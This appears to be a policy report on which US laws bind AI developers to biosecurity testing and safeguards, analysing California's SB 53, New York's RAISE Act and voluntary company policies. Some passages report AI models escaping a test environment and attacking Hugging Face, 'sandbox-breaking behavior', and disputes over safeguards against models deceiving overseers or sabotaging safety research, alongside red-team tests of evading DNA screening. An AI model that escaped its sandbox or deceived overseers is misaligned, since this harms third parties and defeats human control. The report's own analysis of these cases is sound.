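# Which Legal Requirements Count as Binding AI Biosecurity Controls in US Law

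## What makes a requirement binding, and what an AI biosecurity control is

An AI biosecurity control is a requirement to test, safeguard, restrict or withhold an AI model, or an input to one, because someone could misuse it to cause biological harm. AI developers in the United States already do much of this voluntarily. They test models for dangerous knowledge of pathogens, filter the answers, and reserve some versions for vetted laboratories. Whether the law could make them do so depends on a mix of state statutes, federal orders, export rules, criminal law and funding terms.

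A legal instrument counts here as a binding AI biosecurity control if it compels someone to test an AI model for biological risk, to limit the model's release or access to it, or to meet a biosecurity condition before selling to the government or accepting its funding. As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to test a model for biological risk before release. The closest thing to a general control is a state duty to publish a safety framework and follow it, found first in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Federal law binds mostly through export licences, criminal prohibitions and conditions on federal money.

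Two organizations with different aims both describe a gap in federal regulation of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) told Congress in November that no federal legislation gives any agency broad regulatory authority over AI, in biology or elsewhere. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no mandatory federal framework for evaluating a model's biological risk before its public release. The commission has a reason to stress the gap because it campaigns for more spending on biodefense, but the research service advises both parties and has no such reason.

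### The two kinds of AI system

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Statutes usually define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The worry is that these models can guide people through work that once required years of laboratory experience, by searching the literature, reasoning through a protocol and troubleshooting failed steps. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from the Belfer Center, calls this barrier reduction and ranks it as the most immediate misuse risk.

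Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. Well-known examples are Evo 2, which works on whole genomes, and ESM3, which works on proteins. The concern with these models is their ability to design. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The commission points to experiments in late 2025 in which protein design tools rewrote dangerous proteins so that most commercial DNA screening programs missed them. A design is still far from a weapon, because someone has to make and test the molecule, and the Congressional Research Service cautions that many AI-generated designs may not work.

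*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that biology-specific models were trained with between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest used about a hundred times less compute than frontier training runs. A statute with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore covers none of them. Using less compute does not necessarily make these models less capable, since Epoch AI thinks data limits biological models more than compute does.

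The two kinds of system also work together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how a general-purpose agent can choose the right biological tool, run it and interpret its output for a user who could not have run it alone. A rule that covers only one kind of system leaves that combination partly uncovered.

### How good the evidence is

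*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that is the best direct test of the coaching worry. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received safety training and a four-hour session on language models, but no protocols, and they had to work out from an inventory which reagents they needed.

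Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because with nine successes in all, the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with both no benefit and more than a doubling. The group with access to language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A follow-up by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, described in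 a November 2026 digest by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. If bad advice held the novices back, and not only a lack of manual skill, a more accurate model might change the result.

Developers have since described newer models in stronger terms. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capability if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 capability if it can replace the scarce experts needed for a novel one. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, kept the same classification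 for Mythos 5.1. That model scored 0.58 on a virology test where human experts averaged 0.221, but in a test of getting viral DNA past synthesis screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens.

OpenAI's reports are broadly similar. It rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology version of its flagship released on 30 October, as High for biological and chemical risk, one level below the top of its scale, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Outside testers found the next flagship highly capable, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no sudden jump, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

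The company classifications do not measure danger. Anthropic calls its CB-1 label conservative, meaning it could not rule the capability out. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's November decision that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold, but complained that nobody knows what score would have changed that decision. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the previous model, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments. So the developers' evidence supports concern about current models but does not settle how much real-world help they give, and no public wet-lab trial has yet repeated the 2025 experiment with them.

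The available figures on biological AI models measure how many have safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, reviewed more than 360 models for Epoch AI in 2025 and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguard, such as filtered training data or access controls. Epoch AI's larger count covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% have documented safeguards. Over half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models. In this count, 95% of frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

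Epoch AI counted what developers documented and did not test whether any safeguard works. Many of the models design small drug molecules or do other work with little bearing on pathogens, so the low figure is not a failure rate. It does show where a legal duty could change the most. Universities make most of these models, and about 23% of all the models counted have openly available weights, the learned parameters that let anyone run a copy. A rule aimed at large companies with customers to screen would miss most of these models.

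### Where legal force comes from

A requirement is binding if breaking it has a legal consequence. The clearest source of binding requirements is a statute, a law passed by Congress or a state legislature. Courts enforce statutes through fines, injunctions or, for crimes, prison. A state statute binds companies within the state's jurisdiction unless federal law overrides it, which is called preemption.

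Statutes often leave the details to an agency, and regulations the agency issues under that authority are as binding as the statute. For example, federal law authorises the Federal Select Agent Program's rules on who may possess, use or transfer certain listed pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service singles out the program because no overarching federal biosecurity law carries enforceable penalties beyond the program.

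An agency can also use delegated power to issue an order to one company or several. The Commerce Department, for example, can tell a company through a private notice, known as an is-informed letter, that a specified export now needs a licence, even if no general rule about the product exists.

Contracts and grants are binding because the parties agree to them. A university that breaches the terms of a federal grant can lose the money or its eligibility for more. If it knowingly claims payment while hiding a material breach, it also risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. The government can attach funding terms comparatively quickly because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies act, exempts grants and contracts from its usual rulemaking procedure. However, these terms bind only those who take the money.

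Private contracts can contain biosecurity terms too. OpenAI requires organisations that use GPT-Rosalind-6 to restrict access to authorised users and to have qualified people review its output before it informs an experiment. Those terms may well bind the customer, but OpenAI chose them and can waive them, so they are not evidence that US law compels OpenAI to restrict anything.

### Rules, guidance and executive orders

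Much of what the federal government publishes about AI and biology is not backed by any of these sources. Administrative law distinguishes legislative rules from guidance. To create a new duty for the public, an agency must normally issue a legislative rule, which means publishing a proposal, inviting comments and responding to the significant ones before making the rule final. The 1946 act lets agencies skip that procedure for interpretive rules, which explain an existing law, and for statements of policy, which announce how the agency means to use its discretion. Because these documents skip the procedure, they do not have the force of law.

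Under the standard account, which the Supreme Court gave in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), a regulation has the force of law only if Congress delegated the power to make it and the agency followed the procedure Congress laid down. The case is especially relevant here because the Labor Department had relied on an executive order to issue its regulations on releasing government contractors' employment data. The Court found no statute that authorised those disclosure rules, so it refused to treat them as law. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Court held that an agency may change its interpretation of a rule without inviting comment, because the interpretation never had the force of law.

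In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency cannot rely on a policy statement as if it were law. When the agency later acts against a particular company, it must defend the policy on its merits, as though it had never issued the statement. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the same court set aside a document that the EPA called guidance but treated as mandatory for state officials and the plants they licensed. The court found that the document was a binding rule despite its label, and that the EPA had issued it without the required procedure.

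Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models by agreement with their developers, publishes a guide to biological testing. A developer that ignores the guide breaks no law, though a court in a negligence case could consider the guide when deciding what reasonable care required. The guide becomes compulsory only if a statute, regulation or contract adopts it. Something similar has happened in DNA synthesis. An industry group wrote a screening protocol for its members, and requirements for federally funded research adopted the same screening process, according to the Congressional Research Service.

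Most executive orders only direct federal agencies to do things such as draft a policy, start a rulemaking or revise their purchasing. To bind private companies, an order needs authority from a statute or the Constitution. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize steel mills because it had neither. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld orders that cancelled private creditors' court claims on Iranian assets, because Congress had given the President that power in an emergency economic statute. Whether an executive order on AI binds companies therefore depends on which statute authorises it and whether an agency has used that statute.

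### The six-question test

These distinctions yield six questions to put to any instrument:

1. Does the instrument have a source of legal force?
2. Does it bind someone who builds, supplies or uses an AI model?
3. Does it reach biological risk, by name or by definition?
4. Does it demand testing, safeguards or restriction, or only disclosure?
5. Who enforces it, and with what penalty?
6. Is it in force today?

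An instrument counts as a binding AI biosecurity control if it has legal force today, reaches both AI and biological risk, and demands more than disclosure. The third question takes a law's definitions into account because a law can cover biology without having it as its subject. California's statute, for instance, concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines to include mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage caused in certain listed ways, including through biological weapons. The fifth question concerns how strong the duty is in practice, since a large fine that only one overstretched office can seek may deter less than a modest condition on a grant that a laboratory cannot do without.

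No court or agency uses this test, which was made for this report. Its most debatable choice is the fourth question's exclusion of disclosure duties. Counting them as controls would make the list longer, and there is a fair argument for doing so. A company that must publish its biological test results has a reason to run decent tests, because regulators, journalists and competitors will read the results, and a false statement may itself be an offence. But a developer could comply in full by truthfully disclosing that it ran no tests and added no safeguards.

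### The test applied to a voluntary policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good example because its content is about as demanding as anything in the field. Under the policy, the company tests its models against thresholds that include CB-1 and CB-2 and sets safeguards to match. For Mythos 5.1, those safeguards included classifiers that screen conversations in real time, access controls, a bug bounty and protection against theft of the weights. If the policy were law, it would easily pass questions two, three and four, because it applies to a company that builds AI models, covers biological weapons by name, and calls for testing and safeguards.

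The policy fails the first test because it does not come from a statute, regulation, order or contract, and Anthropic can rewrite it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes. The company also adjusts the safeguards themselves. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut by about 85% that month the number of biology requests blocked by Claude Fable 5, the version for general use. Biology blocks fell by roughly another 40% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

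These decisions may have been sensible. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* notes that captopril, a common blood-pressure drug, came out of research on toxic components of snake venom, and a filter that blocks toxin research also blocks that kind of work. Anthropic says the safeguards in version 5.2 are as robust as before. For the test, however, it matters only that the company was free to make these decisions.

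Enforcement, the fifth question, is also internal. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company itself downgraded its earlier verdict on the risk. A voluntary policy provides for no fine in such a case. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers about their practices, but the duty not to mislead people comes from the commission's own statute and does not require companies to keep filters on. On the sixth question, the policy is in operation but has never been in force as law.

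Anthropic keeps a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's statute and European rules, and the CB-1 and CB-2 definitions appear in both documents. A reader therefore cannot tell from a threshold's wording alone whether it is binding. The same threshold can be a voluntary promise in one document and, where California's duty to follow a published framework applies, an enforceable one in the other.

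Outside testing is also voluntary unless a law requires the developer to arrange it. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release. SecureBio found that an early version with the system-level filters disabled rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. The evaluation changed a safeguard before deployment, which is what advocates of mandatory testing hope for, but that does not make it a legal requirement. The same standard applies to federal testing by agreement with CAISI. The agreement may govern how the testing proceeds, but the developer decides whether to sign it.

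### Synthesis screening and incident reporting

Synthesis screening is one of two related kinds of duty that fall outside the definition even when they are compulsory. It means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. It matters to AI risk because a digital design does no harm until someone turns it into physical material, which is why many AI companies support making it mandatory. But the duty falls on those who sell and buy DNA. The White House's screening policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from certified suppliers, and the Congressional Research Service observes that it does not necessarily place responsibilities on the developers of AI models. An AI company that ordered DNA with a federal grant would have to comply as a customer, but the policy would not restrict which models it released.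 Screening therefore fails the second question in most cases, however strict it becomes.

Incident reporting fails the fourth. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company did not claim that they intended harm. A law could require a developer to send the same account to a regulator within days. The regulator would learn something useful and might use other powers in response. But the reporting duty would apply only after the event, and would not have required the developer to test the model or block anyone from using it.

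## California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act

California was the first state to pass a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires the largest developers to write a safety framework that covers biological weapons, publish it and follow it. It does not specify which tests to run or which result should stop a release.

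SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a working group on frontier models, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on the group's report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and listed the changes legislators had made to satisfy opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers.

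### Who the act covers

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the act, which defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

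A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use the amount of computing power that defines such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, so a drug company that trained a frontier model could qualify through its medicine sales alone.

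Whether the Act applies to a biology model depends largely on where the model came from. GPT-Rosalind-6 probably counts as a frontier model, because its compute total includes the compute used to train the OpenAI flagship model it is built on. A university laboratory that downloaded an open-weight frontier model and fine-tuned it on virology data would probably not be a frontier developer, because it would itself have used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

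### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise in one of three ways: the model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

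The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a textbook passage about a pathogen therefore does not create a catastrophic risk under the act. Troubleshooting is harder to fit into this exception. When a model works out why a user's cell culture failed, its advice may not exist anywhere else, even if the underlying facts are publicly available.

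The act also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exception matters for general-purpose agents that operate biological design tools. An agent that only formatted the tool's output might fall within the exception, but one that chose the tool, ran it and explained the result to a novice probably would not.

### What developers must do

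The central duty applies only to large frontier developers. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Those closest to biosecurity are:

- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing both before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
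- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

The remaining subjects include protecting unreleased model weights and managing risks from internal use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but little about safety. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to meet its framework's requirements. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none. Giving a model to an outside group mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment,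 so early access for a tester such as SecureBio does not trigger the reporting requirement.

Under a separate rule for internal use of models, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. A company could therefore use a powerful unreleased model in its own biology research for a long time without publishing a report on it.

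The act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, among other things, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Some redaction makes sense in biology, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker.

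A smaller frontier developer that breaks these rules faces no penalty under the act. The penalty section names only large frontier developers.

### Does the act compel biological testing?

SB 53 requires a large developer to assess whether its frontier models could help with biological weapons, but it does not prescribe a test. This obligation follows from several provisions read together. The act defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer must write and implement these protocols. A framework that omitted biological risks would not meet the definition, and a developer can be penalized for failing to publish a compliant document.

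Other wording in the act leaves the substance to the developer. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each subject, and the thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer". The act does not require laboratory trials with novices, virology questions or attempts by experts to defeat the safeguards. It also sets no score above which a model is too dangerous. A company that had two staff biologists review each model against a checklist could probably comply.

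According to the committee's analysis, the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, which would seem to let a developer answer that it does not assess them at all. That reading is hard to reconcile with the definition of a framework, and a court would normally give the statute's own words more weight than a committee's summary. Still, a developer with a thin framework could cite the phrase to defend it.

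The act counts as a binding AI biosecurity control under the six-question test because it requires each company to comply with its framework. Without that duty, it would be a disclosure law. The strength of the control depends on what each company has promised.

No official can use the act to block a model's release. The act requires no licence, approval or waiting period. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The act provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

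### Example: a developer skips a promised evaluation

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that, before each release, virologists will test whether the new model can guide a novice through growing a virus. The company then falls behind schedule and releases a model without the test.

The company has violated the act by failing to comply with its own framework, even though no statute required the virology test. Good faith is no defence, because that exception covers only misleading statements, but the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. If the company's transparency report claims that it ran the test, the company has probably also made a false statement, and the report itself may not comply if it omits the required summary of the company's assessments.

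Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty, and must first learn of the omission. An outsider might notice that the report gives no virology result, but an employee is more likely to know for certain. The act prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it would not cover an outside biologist hired to run the test.

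The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion. The act does not explain how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether skipping one test before three releases is one violation or three. The penalty section does not require the company to withdraw the model or run the skipped test after release. The attorney general could ask for such an order under the state's general law on unfair business practices, but that use of SB 53 is untested.

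### Example: a developer weakens its framework

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, which took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

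If a framework under SB 53 had contained the pledge, dropping it would almost certainly have been a "material modification", which the act does not define. The developer would have had 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification for the change. For a change made on 24 February 2026, the deadline would have been 26 March.

No official has to approve the justification, and the new framework may be weaker than the old one. The act does not require advance notice of a change, and it is unclear which version binds the developer until the new one is published. A company could in principle adopt a weaker framework, release a model the next day and publish the new text four weeks later. The transparency report would make this harder to hide, because it must summarise the steps the company took to fulfil its framework for that model. However, a developer cannot cure an earlier breach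 by editing the framework.

Anthropic's actual case is less clear-cut because the pledge was in its voluntary policy, and the 30-day rule applied only to the extent that its Frontier Compliance Framework also changed. A company with two documents can keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them carries no penalty under the act. The prohibition on false statements is broader and covers what a developer says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could not have kept advertising the old pledge after abandoning it.

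### Complaints and enforcement so far

The earliest public allegation of a breach concerned cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

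OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it had relied on proxy tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

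The same argument could easily arise over biology. If a framework promises stronger safeguards for a model that gives "significant" help to someone with basic training, the company that wrote the framework will also be the first to interpret "significant". A court can reject that interpretation, but vague wording makes a breach harder to prove. Similarly, whether Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon classifiers broke California law would depend on what the compliance framework promised about contractors' traffic.

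Attorney General Rob Bonta has since sued OpenAI over a different incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older statutes in its caption, the Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

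Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The penalty section of SB 53 offers neither remedy. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case is about hacking, but if the state wins, the same general statutes might also apply to a developer that carelessly tested whether a model could help with pathogens. As of 4 December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 itself appears to have become public.

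The attack also exposed a gap in the act's reporting rules. KQED found that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack under SB 53, which mostly limits reportable incidents to those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. In August OpenAI asked California to amend the law, which it had once opposed. It wanted the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

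### Outside verification under SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed two further bills on 9 September 2026, both about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to create a class of approved assessors called independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide what applicants have to submit, which criteria they must meet and how assessors can lose their approval. The criteria include technical expertise and independence from the company being assessed. An assessor may charge that company market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

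The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly provides that no one must hire an auditing organization or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The law does give developers one incentive to be audited. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

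AB 1405 imposes compulsory requirements on AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered AI audits. Registered auditors must meet independence standards and give the company they audit a signed report. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

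Neither law is an AI biosecurity control today, because neither imposes duties on model developers and the main provisions do not start until 2028 and 2029. They may matter more later, because one objection to mandatory audits has been that there are too few qualified auditors. If California revives the audit duty it cut from SB 53, it will have a way to license the auditors. Illinois has its own audit law.

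### Is the act too weak?

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and keep to it. Anthropic supported SB 53, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules modelled on aviation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes his proposal that qualified third parties be required to test models above a compute threshold for four risks, including biological weapons. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A large company with established testing teams could afford to comply with these rules more easily than a smaller rival, which is a reason to examine the proposal closely but does not make it wrong.

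Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor to write a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. The veto of SB 1047 gives this defence some weight, since a stricter bill might have produced no law at all. The act also made it riskier for large developers to violate their own safety policies. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI released a coding model in violation of the safety policy it had just published. A company that did this at the time risked little beyond embarrassment, but a large developer that did it in 2026 would risk a penalty.

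The more serious weakness is that the act gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises a demanding virology trial can face a penalty for skipping it, but it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to "consider appropriate evaluations." Publishing the frameworks creates the opposite incentive, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare them and ask why one company promises less than another. Since the penalties are small, that comparison may influence large companies more than the threat of a fine.

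### Is it compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. The federal appeals court that covers California has since ruled against the state in two disclosure cases. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material.

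A challenger to SB 53 could argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is also an opinion on a controversial subject. Experts disagree about how much models help with biological weapons. California could answer that the 2024 cases concerned companies' views about other people's speech, whereas SB 53 requires a company to disclose what tests it ran on its own product and what it found. The state's argument is stronger for facts such as test scores and the use of outside evaluators than for a developer's overall judgment of the danger.

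The duty to follow the framework is less exposed to a First Amendment challenge, because running an evaluation or keeping a filter on is conduct. The act is also severable, so a court could strike down the publication duty and leave the rest. But the public would then have no published framework to compare with a company's behaviour, and enforcement would depend even more on insiders. Federal preemption is a separate threat, since the act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

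### What the compute threshold misses

SB 53 excludes nearly all biological AI models because their training uses far less compute than its threshold. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same focus. Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold.

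The act's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. Supporters can argue that a compute threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate before training whether it will exceed it. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would require the company to test a model to learn whether the law applies. The threshold also spares thousands of researchers whose models have little to do with pathogens.

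A lower threshold would not solve the problem, however. A frontier model must first be a foundation model, designed for general output, and a model that produces only protein sequences probably does not meet that definition at any size. The act's review process is unlikely to change this. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but it must keep them focused on frontier foundation models and well-resourced developers. The legislature would still have to pass any change, and to cover specialised genome or protein models it would need a new definition based on their training data or the molecules they can design.

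## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' audit law

New York and Illinois have copied California's basic design, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm, including harm from biological weapons. It later replaced that bill with one close to California's. Illinois added a compulsory annual audit. Both laws are enacted, but as of 4 December 2026 neither imposes a duty on any developer. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, and those in Illinois begin in stages in 2027 and 2028.

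### The bill New York passed in June 2025

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In a memo on the first draft, Bores wrote that AI laboratories should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* also lists a rule against deploying unsafe models, which Bores had left out. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 no longer included the third-party review or the employee protections, but it kept the limit on deployment.

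Two clauses of the passed bill would have controlled biological risk directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required a large developer to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deploying a frontier model, and prohibited deployment if it "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that the developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model committing what would be a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

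The bill required each developer to write down, in detail, how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not prescribe a biology test. The developer also had to record its tests and results precisely enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and keep those records until five years after it stopped deploying the model.

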